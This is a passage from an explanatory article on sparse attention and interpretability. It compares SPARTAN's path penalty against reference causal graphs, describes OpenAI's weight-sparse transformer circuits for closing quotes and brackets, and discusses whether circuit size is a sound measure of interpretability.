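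- Counting active features per token, with transcoders of equal accuracy, would show whether its vectors hold more at once.
- Measuring how many words influence each vector, as Meister and colleagues did for classifiers, would show whether mixing had increased or decreased.
- Repeating the training with the feed-forward networks frozen would show how sparse attention can become when nothing can move there.

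### SPARTAN, where the right answer is known

The gates and the constrained objective come from *SPARTAN* (2024) by Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, who all also worked on the language models. SPARTAN is a transformer that predicts how objects will move, and its tokens are objects such as balls, paddles or vehicles. It is designed to find a local causal graph, which records which objects affect which others at a particular moment. Two billiard balls far apart have no edge between them, but gain one when they are about to collide.

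SPARTAN penalises paths through all the layers, while the method for language models penalises the edges in each layer separately. If Aˡ is the table of open gates in layer l and I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual stream, the number of paths between every two tokens is

(Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

In the earlier phrase "the key to the cabinets", suppose there is one edge from "key" to "cabinets" in the first layer and one from "cabinets" to the last position in the second. An edge penalty counts two edges, while a path penalty counts three paths because it also includes the indirect route from "key" to the last position. If the two edges swapped layers, there would be no indirect route and both penalties would count two. So only the path penalty discourages the mixing through intermediate positions that makes attention maps misleading.

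Two of Lei and colleagues' three environments were simulations with known causes, so they could also compare their edges with the correct ones. The table gives the average number of edges that differed from the reference graph, followed by the prediction error. Lower is better for both.

| | Pong | Physics simulation | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing edges, SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Differing edges, ordinary transformer | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
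| Prediction error, SPARTAN | 8.60 | 246.6 | 0.52 |
| Prediction error, ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 265.5 | 0.51 |

The ordinary transformer's attention weights are never exactly zero, so the researchers treated weights below a threshold as missing edges. They chose the threshold that best matched the reference graph, which favours the ordinary model. SPARTAN still matched the reference much more closely, and its predictions were about as accurate. For the traffic data, the reference came from human judgements, which the researchers call subjective.

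Removing vehicles that should not matter changed the ordinary transformer's error by about 33% and SPARTAN's by less than 22%. SPARTAN keeps objects with closed gates in the softmax denominator, which may account for part of the change in its error.

SPARTAN provides the best evidence that penalising connections can make attention agree with real causes, but it depends on conditions that language does not offer. The researchers used exact outlines to give the model each object as a separate token from the start. Words in a sentence have no reference graph of causes to check attention against, and the method for language models dropped the path penalty. The language-model experiments can show that a circuit has become smaller, but not that its edges are correct. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds on SPARTAN and keeps the path penalty, but again applies the method to physical systems.

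### A clear circuit with fully dense attention

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers instead keep dense softmax attention and make the weights sparse, with only about one parameter in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Some of the circuits that the researchers understood best depend on attention being dense.

One circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a string in Python code. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects the opening mark and another detects its type. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a nonzero parameter.

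Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two, which depends on how deeply the lists are nested. One head has a query close to zero and nearly constant keys, so its scores are all about equal and softmax gives every token nearly the same weight. The head's value is positive at each opening bracket, so its output is the share of tokens that are opening brackets. An attention map of this head would be almost uniform over the whole text and would look uninformative.

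A second head uses the share to detect nested lists. A sink, which is a learned term in the softmax denominator, sets the depth threshold. If the content's score is well below the sink's, the sink takes the attention weight and the head adds nothing. If it is well above, the content gets the weight and the head signals a nested list. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that models with such learned sinks have cleaner attention circuits and only slightly higher loss.

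The researchers used this description to predict mistakes. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat, and it did fail to close such lists correctly. The researchers also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and it did. Dilution by long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

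Exact zeros would affect this circuit differently in entmax and gated heads. If an entmax head attended only to the opening brackets, their weights would add up to one and the output would be the same for one bracket or five, so the count would be lost. A gated head could close the edges to all other tokens without changing its output, because their values are about zero and they would stay in the denominator. Its attention map would show only the brackets, which would make it much easier to read. But the map would no longer help explain why long lists cause errors, since the tokens responsible would have zero weight.

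These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers doubt that such models will ever match the leading ones. By comparison, making attention sparse in an existing model took one or two weeks on a single processor.

### Circuit size as a measure of interpretability

Both lines of work use circuit size as their main measure, which OpenAI's researchers call "only a proxy for interpretability". They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. The bracket circuit uses only four edges in its simplified form, but its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The channels of a small circuit can therefore have many other connections that matter for other tasks.

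Circuit size also depends on which units are counted. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made up of activations inside the feed-forward networks were about 100 times smaller than circuits made up of those networks' outputs. This reduction is as large as the greatest reduction in attention edges from sparse training, and it required no change to the model.

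Small circuits also do not require a sparser network. *Self-Ablating Transformers: More Interpretability, Less Sparsity* forced small language models to select a limited number of neurons and attention units at a time. Their circuits became more localised, even though the models became less sparse overall.

The search shows what a head in a small circuit does on one task, but the head can also have other jobs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that a component can have different functions on different kinds of input. OpenAI's circuits are somewhat less prone to this problem, because a single circuit has to work for every example of a task. The researchers also checked some of the circuit's parts on ordinary training text, where only some kept a single meaning.

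Barez and colleagues, who include the first author of the post-training paper, propose five criteria for judging explanations, none of which is the explanation's size. The criteria are whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it is stable across repeated runs, whether its parts are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use it.

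By these criteria, the experiments on sparse attention are strongest on coverage and sufficiency, since the circuits had to recover 90% of the model's preference with the other heads frozen. They are weaker on stability because the published results come from one sparse version of each model, and a second training run might produce different circuits. Nobody outside the original group appears to have repeated the experiments. OpenAI's researchers tested necessity more directly by ablating only the circuit.

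The experiments on sparse attention did not involve human participants, so it is unknown how much a circuit of 9 heads helps a person compared with one of 61. The bracket circuit suggests a test in which two groups of people could study the same task, one with the circuit from the original GPT-2 and the other with the circuit from the sparse version, and then predict which new prompts their model would fail on.
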